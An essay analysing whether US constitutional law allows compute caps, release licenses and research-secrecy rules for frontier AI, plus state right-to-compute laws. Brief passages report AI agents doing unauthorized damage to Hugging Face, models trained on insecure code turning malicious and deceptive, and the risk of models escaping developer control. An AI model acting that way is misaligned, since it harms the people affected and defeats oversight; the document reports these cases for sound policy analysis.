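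Congress could well have both reasons. In the TikTok case, the government wanted to stop China both from collecting Americans' data and from secretly manipulating what they watched. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide which test applies to a law with both kinds of reasons. It found that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone, and it cited a House report that dealt mainly with that concern. Sponsors of a compute cap would therefore be wise to assemble enough evidence about hacking and loss of control to justify the cap without mentioning what chatbots tell people.

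#### Does the cap restrict too much?

If the cap is content-neutral, it faces intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher point out that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so the government would have little trouble showing an important interest here. It would have more trouble showing that the cap does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

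The TikTok ruling helps the government. TikTok suggested several milder measures, including disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing, but the Court held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive one. It also gave substantial deference to Congress's predictions, because lawmakers often have to act before the evidence is complete. That deference matters for a cap, which is meant to prevent harms from systems that do not yet exist.

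However, the Court stressed that the TikTok ban was conditional, because the app could keep operating under a new owner. A developer subject to a flat cap could do nothing to qualify for an exception, however safe its model was. The Court added that the government had not ignored milder measures already known to work. Massachusetts had ignored such measures in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), when it kept people 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances without seriously trying the narrower laws that other places used. To defend a cap, Congress would have to explain why testing and security rules were not enough.

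Courts are also suspicious of laws that close off an entire medium. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled against Ladue, Missouri, which had banned most signs at private homes and so prevented a resident from protesting the Gulf War in her own window. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would limit how far AI could improve as a medium but leave today's models in use, so it would be easier to defend than one that also outlawed them.

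Mark and Scher are more pessimistic about caps. They warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright ban on development comes close to a classic prior restraint, a direct order not to publish. Their warning seems too strong for a limit on compute alone, because a developer could still train a smaller model on any text and let it discuss any subject. But it would fit a ban on "persuasive AI" very well, because lawmakers would be restricting models for their effect on readers.

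### The release license

The release license allows safe models onto the market, so it restricts less than a flat cap at the same level would. But it gives officials the power to decide whether a particular product may reach the public, and courts have long distrusted that power when the product is speech.

#### Safeguards against censorship

Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's film censors, although the state conceded that they would have approved it. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled against the censors and set three requirements for film censorship. The censor must promptly approve a film or go to court, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

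The Court relaxed these requirements for some business licenses in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990). Dallas required adult bookstores and similar businesses to get a license, and the ordinance failed because it set no effective deadline for the inspections they had to pass. But the lead opinion did not require the city to start the court case or bear the burden of proof, because an owner whose whole business depends on a license has good reason to sue.

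A large AI developer is more like the Dallas businesses than like Freedman, because it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and can afford lawyers. A university group that wants to publish its model weights has much less money at stake and may give up. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to justify every refusal in court.

The lighter requirements for content-neutral permits come from *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than fifty people in its parks, and organizers of rallies for legal marijuana challenged the requirement after officials refused some of their applications. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the *Freedman* procedures did not apply, because the city was managing its parks rather than judging messages. Mark and Scher conclude that neutral permit systems need no procedural safeguards,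 which goes slightly too far, because the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge check their decisions.

Vague standards let officials hide their real reasons for refusing a permit or license. In 1963, Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse a parade permit if officials thought that "public welfare" or "good order" required it. The police arrested the minister Fred Shuttlesworth for leading a civil rights march without a permit, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969. An AI license that officials could refuse for any "unacceptable danger" would have a similar weakness unless regulations defined the phrase. The agency could instead publish specific tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help, and the score that would disqualify a model.

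#### Is a safety test content-based?

Suppose evaluators ask a model to help a novice grow a dangerous virus and then grade its answer. If the agency refuses a license because of what the answer says, the rule appears to restrict speech because of its topic. The government could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule is not content-based just because an official has to read a sign to apply it. But Austin's officials only checked whether a sign advertised something at another location, while the AI evaluators would look for specific scientific content.

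The U.S. Supreme Court's more recent decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder to argue, as Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein did in Lawfare, that such tests target only what a model makes possible. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who used only conversation, challenged the ban, and the state replied that it was regulating treatment. The Court held that a law regulating the content of speech is still subject to close review even if it mostly regulates conduct.

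According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court applied strict scrutiny to Colorado's law, which regulated talk therapy based on the counselor's viewpoint. The release license differs in an important way, because testing whether a model helps with viruses does not favor one opinion over another. Still, *Chiles* makes it risky for the government to rely on calling a test of written answers a regulation of conduct.

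The government would have a better argument if evaluators tested what a model can do with software tools, for example by running it on an isolated network and recording whether it steals a password file. The model's commands are text, but the test measures their effect on the network. The government could make a good case that a license based on such results is content-neutral, while a license based on answers about biology should probably be designed to survive strict scrutiny.

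Mark and Scher also object that developers might have to retrain a model to pass a required test. Training can have unexpected side effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Safety training can also strengthen a model's political slant. A required test could therefore change what a model says about an election, even if regulators care only about weapons.

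Mark and Scher respond that the tests aim to prevent misuse, not to suppress opinions. They contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. The government's aim would help its case, but a court could still count the side effects as a burden on speech. An agency could reduce that burden by letting each developer choose its own remedy, such as retraining the model, filtering requests or giving biology tools only to verified laboratories.

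Testing a model's values would be much riskier in court than testing its abilities, because an official who can refuse a license over views the official considers wrong, such as a model's view of authority or fairness, is judging ideas. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating what developers write in the documents that set out their models' values raises First Amendment problems.

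#### How courts weigh claims about security

If a court finds the license content-based, the license must survive strict scrutiny. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers to resolve disputes peacefully under international law. Both were on the US list of terrorist organizations, so federal law prohibited giving them training or expert advice. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because even peaceful help could free up a group's resources for violence. The Court did not require proof that any particular lesson would lead to an attack.

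Mark and Scher consider *Holder* crucial for AI because it lets the government act on a forecast. They argue that releasing a dangerous open-weight model would similarly save terrorists time and money. However, the ban in *Holder* applied only to people working with listed foreign groups. Anyone could still defend those groups independently, and the Court expressly declined to say that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations. A developer that publishes a model offers it to everyone, and most users have harmless purposes.

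The Court has deferred less to the government when foreign threats were not involved. In 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because the state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. It held that under strict scrutiny the state bore the risk of uncertain evidence. An agency regulating AI would ask for the deference the Court gave in *Holder*, while a developer would argue that the video game ruling should apply.

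In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the TikTok law under strict scrutiny, accepting both data collection and covert manipulation by China as compelling reasons for it. The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the law, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny and relied on data collection alone. It respected the government's judgment about Chinese intelligence even though no one had yet shown that China used the app to collect data. It based its ruling on public evidence rather than the classified material the government had submitted.

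The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky criticized this deference in the ABA Journal. An American developer would have an easier argument for limiting the ruling, because the Court wrote that a law targeting any other speaker would need a separate inquiry, and no foreign adversary controls Anthropic or OpenAI. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

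If the government justifies a rule by the risk of a biological attack, judges can easily understand the danger, but it comes partly from what people read, which points toward strict scrutiny. Loss of control is a more neutral reason, but Mark and Scher feared in 2025 that some judges would find it too abstract. The government can point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents did unauthorized damage to a company. The attack does not prove that a future model would cause a catastrophe, but it makes the danger much less hypothetical.

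The government could try to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that dangerous answers are not protected speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein suggest in Lawfare that courts might treat them as part of a crime or as material support for terrorists. In 1997 a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a guide for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that appeal, that it meant to help criminals. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't intend that, and *Chiles* describes the categories of unprotected speech as few and narrow.

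Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a license requirement does not become an unconstitutional ban just because developers cannot yet make a model safe enough to pass. If experts can get a model to design a new bioweapon, they say, a state can reasonably make the developer wait until it has better safeguards. But they agree that a state could not reject every application unread or deliberately set a standard that no one could ever meet. A court would therefore want to see a real connection between the passing score and the danger.

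### The secrecy rule

A scientist who publishes a training method is plainly speaking to other people, so the government could not defend a secrecy rule by questioning whether code or model weights count as speech. The rule also applies only to certain subjects and, worse for the government, is a prior restraint.

Such restraints can be lawful. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court refused to let the state shut down a scandal sheet but said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. An enemy would need only the date to know where to attack.

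The Pentagon Papers case showed how narrow this exception is. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, gave the *New York Times* most of the 7,000-page history. The newspaper began publishing extracts on June 13, 1971, and the Nixon administration soon got a court order to stop it. On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that publication could continue. The brief unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and each of the nine justices wrote a separate opinion.

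Justice Potter Stewart's requirement of certain, immediate harm came from one of those separate opinions, which Justice Byron White joined, and the Court as a whole did not adopt it. Mark and Scher still treat it as the standard for AI secrecy, and a cautious lawmaker should do the same. White also stressed that Congress had not authorized the order Nixon's lawyers sought, so a secrecy rule passed by Congress would be easier to defend.

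#### The hydrogen-bomb article

Congress had passed such a law for nuclear secrets, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which now covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy. Information in this category is secret automatically, even if a private company or a university creates it. In 1954 Congress let industry use more of this research. Officials can also declassify information if that would not create an undue risk.

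In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. Howard Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public sources and interviews, and the magazine planned to print his article, "The H-Bomb Secret". Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish it because he feared that a mistaken ruling in its favor could contribute to nuclear annihilation. He considered the Pentagon Papers different because they were mostly a history of past events, and he noted that the act specifically allowed the government to seek such an order.

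The order lasted about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November. The appeals court never ruled on Warren's decision, so it binds no other court. The Supreme Court has never decided whether automatic secrecy for private research is constitutional.

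Prosecutors have rarely tested the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy provisions in court, so their long survival does not show that courts approve of them. A trial can force the government to confirm or reveal the secrets it wants to protect, and officials often prefer to discipline leakers privately. When prosecutors do bring charges, they tend to use the Espionage Act. In 2008, for example, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under that law, although the documents he had passed to an Israeli agent included restricted nuclear data, according to Mark and Scher.

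#### Why AI research is a harder case

By 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. A better training method, by contrast, has many harmless uses, and someone would still have to obtain chips, train a model and misuse it before anyone was hurt, so the government would struggle to show that publishing the method would surely cause immediate harm. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no one had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The Hugging Face attack has weakened that point, but the government would still have to connect a particular research paper to a particular disaster.

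The secrecy rule would also be difficult to define. Nuclear weapons are a specialized field, but a technique that halves the cost of training a dangerous model would probably work just as well for training models that translate documents or read X-rays. A definition broad enough to catch every important method would cover much of computer science, while a narrow one would leave researchers free to publish methods that officials hadn't thought to list.

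Supporters of secrecy can point to 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues voluntarily chose not to publish certain nuclear findings, including measurements showing that graphite could help run a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The episode suggests that withholding one technical result can sometimes matter a great deal, and it shows that scientists can agree to do so themselves, which raises no First Amendment problem.

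The government has more freedom to impose secrecy on people who work for it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the prepublication review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though it had not claimed that the book contained classified information. A similar agreement could cover researchers in a government AI program, but it would not bind a university group using its own money and chips, or a company that wants to publish its own research.

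### Making the rules easier to defend

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval regulation even if the First Amendment protects AI models, because a license with clear standards and appeals differs from a ban on publication. They expect the Pentagon Papers standard to be the main obstacle to secrecy rules for AI research. Their doubts about secrecy are especially credible because they favor tight control of dangerous AI. Their optimism about licensing is somewhat less reliable, since they wrote before *Chiles*. They advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI strong protection.

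Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the weights of open-weight models are speech but argues that any license for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the government would lose little by setting a deadline for its decisions and giving reasons, even if courts later decide that weights are not speech. If courts decide that they are, a license without these protections could be struck down just when officials need it.

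To follow the licensing cases, such a law might give the agency 30 days to test a model. If the agency found a danger, it would have to publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could and ask a judge to extend the delay. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The agency would have to pay for enough experts in advance, but officials could not block a model simply by never answering.

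| Rule | Easier to defend if | Harder to defend if |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | It covers all types of models, allows waivers for safe ones and expires unless Congress renews it | It singles out chatbots, bans existing models or rests on complaints about what AI tells people |
| Release license | It tests actions, publishes the passing scores and gives developers a quick decision and appeal | Officials judge a model's opinions, use vague standards or can delay indefinitely |
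| Secrecy rule | It covers a short list of findings that would lead almost directly to mass casualties, with a judge reviewing each restraint | It covers AI research in general, or information that is already public |

To strike down an entire law under the First Amendment, a challenger usually has to show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its lawful ones. That would be difficult to show for a compute cap that also covers weather and protein models, although a chatbot company could still ask for an exemption for itself. Congress could also help part of the release license survive by putting the hacking tests and the biology tests in separate sections and stating that each should stand without the other. A court that rejected the biology tests as content-based could then leave the hacking tests in force.

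## Do owners of chips and models have a legal right to run them?

Owners of chips and AI models have some legal protection for running them, but it is weak against Congress. Montana has a law that limits how its state and local officials can restrict computing, and several other states have considered copying it. Under the US Constitution, the government may have to pay owners if a rule makes their property worthless, and it usually has to give a company a hearing before revoking its license. Neither requirement would stop Congress from capping AI capability.

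### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed that April, was the first such law in any state, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Legislators found that the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Any restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must therefore be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". In effect, the Act applies strict scrutiny to rules that courts would otherwise mostly treat as ordinary economic regulation.

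The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: requiring risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, acting against fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centers. The list is open-ended, and a court would surely also accept preventing a biological attack. The state would find it harder to prove that no less restrictive rule would work.

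The Act's wording is also ambiguous. Its test applies to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read this clause as describing every such restriction, or as requiring the challenger to prove the infringement first. On the second reading the Act adds little, because a challenger who can prove a violation of the state constitution hardly needs it.

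As introduced in January 2025, Montana's bill required companies to be able to shut down an AI system that controls critical infrastructure and return the facility to human control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*. Legislators removed that duty, and the final Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the company can write after it starts using the system. The Act doesn't require human oversight, although Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, a group that supports these laws, say that the leading examples pair freedom to compute with risk policies and human oversight.

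### The bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that drafts bills for state legislators, adopted a model bill based on Montana's law in August 2025, four months after Montana's became law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls the two texts nearly identical. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies the findings, the test and the list of compelling interests, but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy.

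New Hampshire legislators tried to go further with a constitutional amendment stating that the right of individuals to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". A committee voted 17–0 against it, according to FastDemocracy's *Relating to the right to compute*, and the state House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026. In March the House passed HB 1124, an ordinary bill much like Montana's. The Senate sent it for further study, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

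The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) would bind cities and state agencies but expressly not the legislature, which makes it narrower than Montana's law. It would also protect the "development" and "deployment" of computing resources, which is broader than Montana's "own or make use of" and fits AI training better. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists no vote by the full House, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the two-year session ends.

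The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) went to a House committee in January 2026, with no later step recorded. Gizmodo reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee.

### Tools, conduct and permission

Supporters of a right to compute want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), which Barkley also wrote, argues that state laws already prohibit almost all harmful uses of AI. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the person used a chatbot. On this view, a right to compute protects universities and small firms from bans imposed on a new chip or model only because it is powerful, and it makes the government prove that a restriction is needed.

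That burden of proof could decide a case about frontier AI, because the evidence on future risks is uncertain. Under Montana's test, ambiguous evidence would count against a state agency that wanted to license large training runs, as it did against California in the video game case. The focus on conduct also relies on punishment afterward, which is enough for most fraud but not for an attack that kills thousands of people.

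Barkley and Chinault fear that permission rules will spread from large developers to everyone else, until officials can tell a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. They accept that California's vetoed SB 1047 was aimed only at the largest developers, but think it would have set a precedent. A home computer performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 32,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the thresholds now in American law. It would need only about three years to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would start requiring reports. The fear is therefore much more reasonable for very low thresholds than for current American ones.

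Critics reply that companies that build data centers may benefit most. Evidence from Montana partly supports them. Local officials there say the Act has made it harder for the public to regulate unpopular development, Vanderby (2026) reported in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. In October 2026, Missoula's city council passed an ordinance to keep data centers from expanding within city limits. The ordinance broadened the definition of a data center to close what city staff called a "loophole", according to Weiss (2026) in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*.

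CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, then sued the city, arguing that the ban violates the Right to Compute Act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city's most obvious defense is the Act's exception for nuisances. But a nuisance is a problem caused by a particular building, such as noise at night, and a general ban also keeps out quiet buildings. The city would have to explain why limits on noise, water and power were not enough. Because the case is about where computers may be housed, any ruling will do little to settle how capable a model may legally become.

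### What the next legislature can do

A legislature can take away a right that exists only in statute. If Montana's legislature decided in 2027 to license large AI models, it could repeal the Right to Compute Act, add an exception to it, or declare that the license is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act's definitions cover laws passed by any branch of state government, but one legislature cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute. Ohio's bill makes this limit clearer by leaving the legislature out altogether.

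Montana's legislators said that the state constitution already contains the right. If they are correct, the right also binds future legislatures. But courts decide what a constitution means, and a judge may treat the legislature's finding as an opinion. New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment would have avoided this problem, which is probably also why it was harder to pass.

Another objection is that the Act protects only "lawful purposes", and legislators decide what is lawful. If a state makes it a crime to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner of the chips no longer has a lawful purpose and so loses the protection. A court could avoid this result by judging the purpose separately from the computation. A company that trains a model to translate medical records would then have a lawful purpose regardless of how many operations it uses. That reading makes sense for city ordinances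 and agency rules, because cities and agencies could otherwise avoid the Act by making the activity illegal. It doesn't protect owners from the legislature, which can amend the Act.

### Why Montana cannot bind Congress

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law, so a federal cap would apply in Montana despite the state's Right to Compute Act. The Act defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government and includes a disclaimer that nothing in it preempts federal law. ALEC's template has the same disclaimer.

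In 2009 Montana declared that guns made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation. Gary Marbut, a gun-rights advocate, wanted to make and sell a small rifle called the Montana Buckaroo without a federal license. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit ruled against him, relying on *Raich*, the homegrown marijuana case. The federal government would have an easier case for regulating chips bought from Nvidia and a model sold across the country.

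Montana could refuse to help enforce a federal limit on AI development. In Printz v. United States (1997), a case brought by a Montana sheriff, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local officers run background checks on gun buyers. By the same rule, Congress could not order Montana's police to inspect data centers, but it could send federal inspectors.

### Would a compute cap be a taking?

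To challenge a cap set by Congress, an owner needs a right under the federal Constitution. The Fifth Amendment says that the government may not take private property for public use without "just compensation", so if a cap were a taking, Congress could keep the cap and pay the owners.

Consider an invented company that has spent $3 billion on 100,000 AI chips. The chips are like those in the European Commission's example and run at half their peak speed, so together they perform about 4.95 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 117 days. Congress then bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit the chips would reach in

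10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4.95 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second) ≈ 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days.

The company may still run any existing model, train smaller ones, rent out the chips or sell them.

#### The Penn Central test

Courts would probably start with *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The Penn Central railroad company owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty stories on top of it. The city's landmarks commission refused permission. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action, and held that the city owed no compensation.

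On economic impact, the Court looked at the whole property and not just the airspace where the tower would have stood. The railroad could keep using the terminal and earn a reasonable return. The chip owner likewise could not treat "large training runs" as separate property that Congress had destroyed. If the cap reduced the value of the chips from $3 billion to $2.4 billion, the owner would lose 20 percent, and courts have refused compensation for much larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in one district, although a brickmaker said the ban cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

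The loss could be greater than the owner expects, because the cap would affect every frontier developer at once. If they all tried to rent out their spare chips, rental prices would fall. The chips would still be useful for running models, which people do on an enormous scale.

An owner's expectations depend largely on when it bought its chips. A company that bought them before anyone in government talked about compute thresholds has a better claim than one that bought them in late 2026, when several bills were before Congress. Knowing about a possible restriction does not automatically defeat a claim, but it makes it harder to argue that the rule upset a reasonable plan. The owner's argument would be strongest if it had bought the chips in reliance on a federal license for the same training run that the rule restricts.

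The character of the action also favors the government, because courts find a taking more readily when officials seize or occupy property than when they limit its use. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines so that the miners would dig for metals the military needed. The mine owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines or the equipment. The chip owner would point out that the gold mine order was a temporary wartime measure, whereas a cap might be permanent.

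#### Feathers, chips and finished models

*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) weakens the claim further. Federal rules barred dealers in Native American artifacts from selling objects that contained eagle feathers, even objects legally owned before the birds were protected. The Supreme Court unanimously found no taking, because the dealers could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. It compared property to a bundle of rights and held that losing one of them is not always a taking. The invented company would keep more of its rights than the dealers did, since it could still sell its chips.

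A finished model is a harder case. Suppose a developer lawfully spends $500 million training a model, and Congress then forbids anyone to run it at all. The developer could still use its chips for other work, but the weights would have no value. Mark and Scher warn that the government may have to compensate a developer for money already spent on a model. *Andrus* would help the government if the rule banned only public release, because the developer could still use the model internally.

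Even that developer might lose. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must usually pay the owner when it removes all economic value from land. The Court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale. That remark was not necessary to the decision, so a later court could limit it. Congress could reduce the risk of having to pay by acting before training starts, when the developer has less to lose.

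#### Secrets and seized property

A license might require the developer to hand over weights, training methods or test results. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main precedent on what the government may do with them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data to get approval to sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the agency could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms when it applied.

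*Monsanto* does little to help a chip owner challenge a cap, since a cap doesn't require anyone to disclose secrets, but it matters more for licensing. A licensing law is much less open to challenge if it states in advance who will see a developer's secrets than if the government promises secrecy and later breaks the promise. Still, the government cannot justify every demand by calling it a condition of the license. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Marvin and Laura Horne, California raisin growers whom federal rules had required to surrender part of their crop. It held that this was a taking, and that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can grant in exchange for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about permits to sell dangerous chemicals. An AI agency and developers would therefore disagree about whether frontier models are more like pesticides or raisins.

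The raisin case also means that the government would have to pay if it confiscated the invented company's chips for its own use. It might also have to pay if it attached monitoring equipment to them. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a cable company's box on her roof, but it said that a state may require landlords to install smoke detectors. Congress would therefore be wise to make chip owners install and own any monitoring devices, rather than attach government equipment to their machines.

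### Refusing or withdrawing a license

Due process requires the government to act fairly when it deprives someone of life, liberty or property, but it doesn't give everyone affected by a general rule a right to a hearing. In 1915 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint from a Denver property owner who had no chance to be heard before the state raised the taxable value of all property in the city. People affected by such a rule have to rely on elections. A chip owner therefore has no right to a hearing before Congress adopts a cap, but might have one if an agency decided that the owner's cluster broke the rules.

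A company that applies for its first license has a fairly weak claim, according to Mark and Scher. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a Wisconsin university did not renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing, because he had only hoped for another year. A developer that hopes to get a license is in a similar position, even if it has spent money designing the model. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to say exactly when an entitlement begins, and to let licenses expire unless the agency renews them.

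Drafters face an unavoidable trade-off in deciding how much discretion to give licensing officials. A law that lets officials refuse a license for almost any reason gives applicants little claim to one, but it is easier to attack as a restraint on speech. Requiring the agency to license every model that passes published tests makes the law safer under the First Amendment, but it gives an applicant that passes a good argument that it is entitled to a license. A fair procedure for refusals is a small burden by comparison, so Congress should provide one in either case.

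A company that already has a license is in a much stronger position. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover the possible damages. The state did not first consider whether the driver was at fault. The Supreme Court held that it had to find a reasonable possibility of fault before suspending a license. By analogy, an agency would usually have to tell a developer what was wrong with its model and listen to its response before withdrawing the license.

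Courts decide how much procedure is necessary using the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. A wrong decision about a frontier model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and small changes in a test can alter its result, so letting the developer check the agency's evaluation would be valuable. But a delay of several weeks could be disastrous if the model were helping people attack hospitals.

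In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterward. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food it considered rotten before the owner could object. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an imminent danger from AI the same way, but only with evidence of an emergency. Unlike destroyed food, a model on a company's servers can be switched back on if the agency turns out to be wrong. This supports a short suspension followed by a quick hearing more strongly than a final withdrawal without one.

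### Unequal treatment and unwritten rights

The Constitution also guarantees equal protection of the laws, but courts don't give AI companies the special protection they give racial groups, so a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would normally need only a rational basis. A legislature may generally deal with a problem in steps and let existing businesses carry on. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a New Orleans ban on pushcart food vendors in the French Quarter that exempted those who had worked there for at least eight years. A cap could probably also let a rival of the invented company keep selling a larger model it had finished a month earlier.

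A single company can sometimes win by showing that officials treated it differently from others for no rational reason. Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of her land, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. In 2000 the Supreme Court let her suit go ahead. Mark and Scher think an AI developer is very unlikely to win this way, because developers and their models differ in many ways that could justify different treatment. They still advise an agency to keep careful records of a company's failures if it often refuses that company licenses.

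The owners' remaining claim would rest on substantive due process, the doctrine that protects some fundamental rights the Constitution does not mention, such as the right to marry. In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), the Supreme Court required such a right to be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The Court has not applied this test consistently, but Mark and Scher conclude that no version of it would yield a right to technological innovation. For several decades before 1937, the Court also often struck down limits on business, but since then it has treated them as ordinary economic regulation.

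Supporters of a right to compute would describe the tradition more broadly. Barkley and Chinault write that Americans have long assumed they may own tools, experiment with them and build new things without first asking the state. That fairly describes much of American history and is part of the moral case for such a right. But Americans have also long accepted safety rules for powerful machines. Congress began requiring inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, after a series of deadly explosions.

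## May states, localities and courts impose limits on their own?

A state can probably limit the AI models that companies build or sell within its borders, because no federal law now forbids it, though Congress could pass one. States and cities have stronger legal authority to block data centers, but doing so does little to limit how capable models become. Courts can order a company to stop a dangerous practice, such as testing hacking agents without proper containment, but they are much less likely to order an entire industry to stop developing frontier models.

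### How far a state's law can reach

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or unduly burden interstate trade. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It matters for AI because a company may train a model in Texas, run it on servers in Virginia and sell access to it in California.

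The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers who could not vote in California. The Supreme Court upheld it 5–4. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Court rejected that argument because many ordinary state laws have that effect.

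Under *Ross*, a state would have a good chance of defending a law that forbids companies from offering its residents any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It could also defend a cap on training inside the state. But the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state. California would have difficulty defending a law that stopped a Texas company from training a model in Texas for its own staff, even though a model that escaped its developer's control could harm Californians from anywhere.

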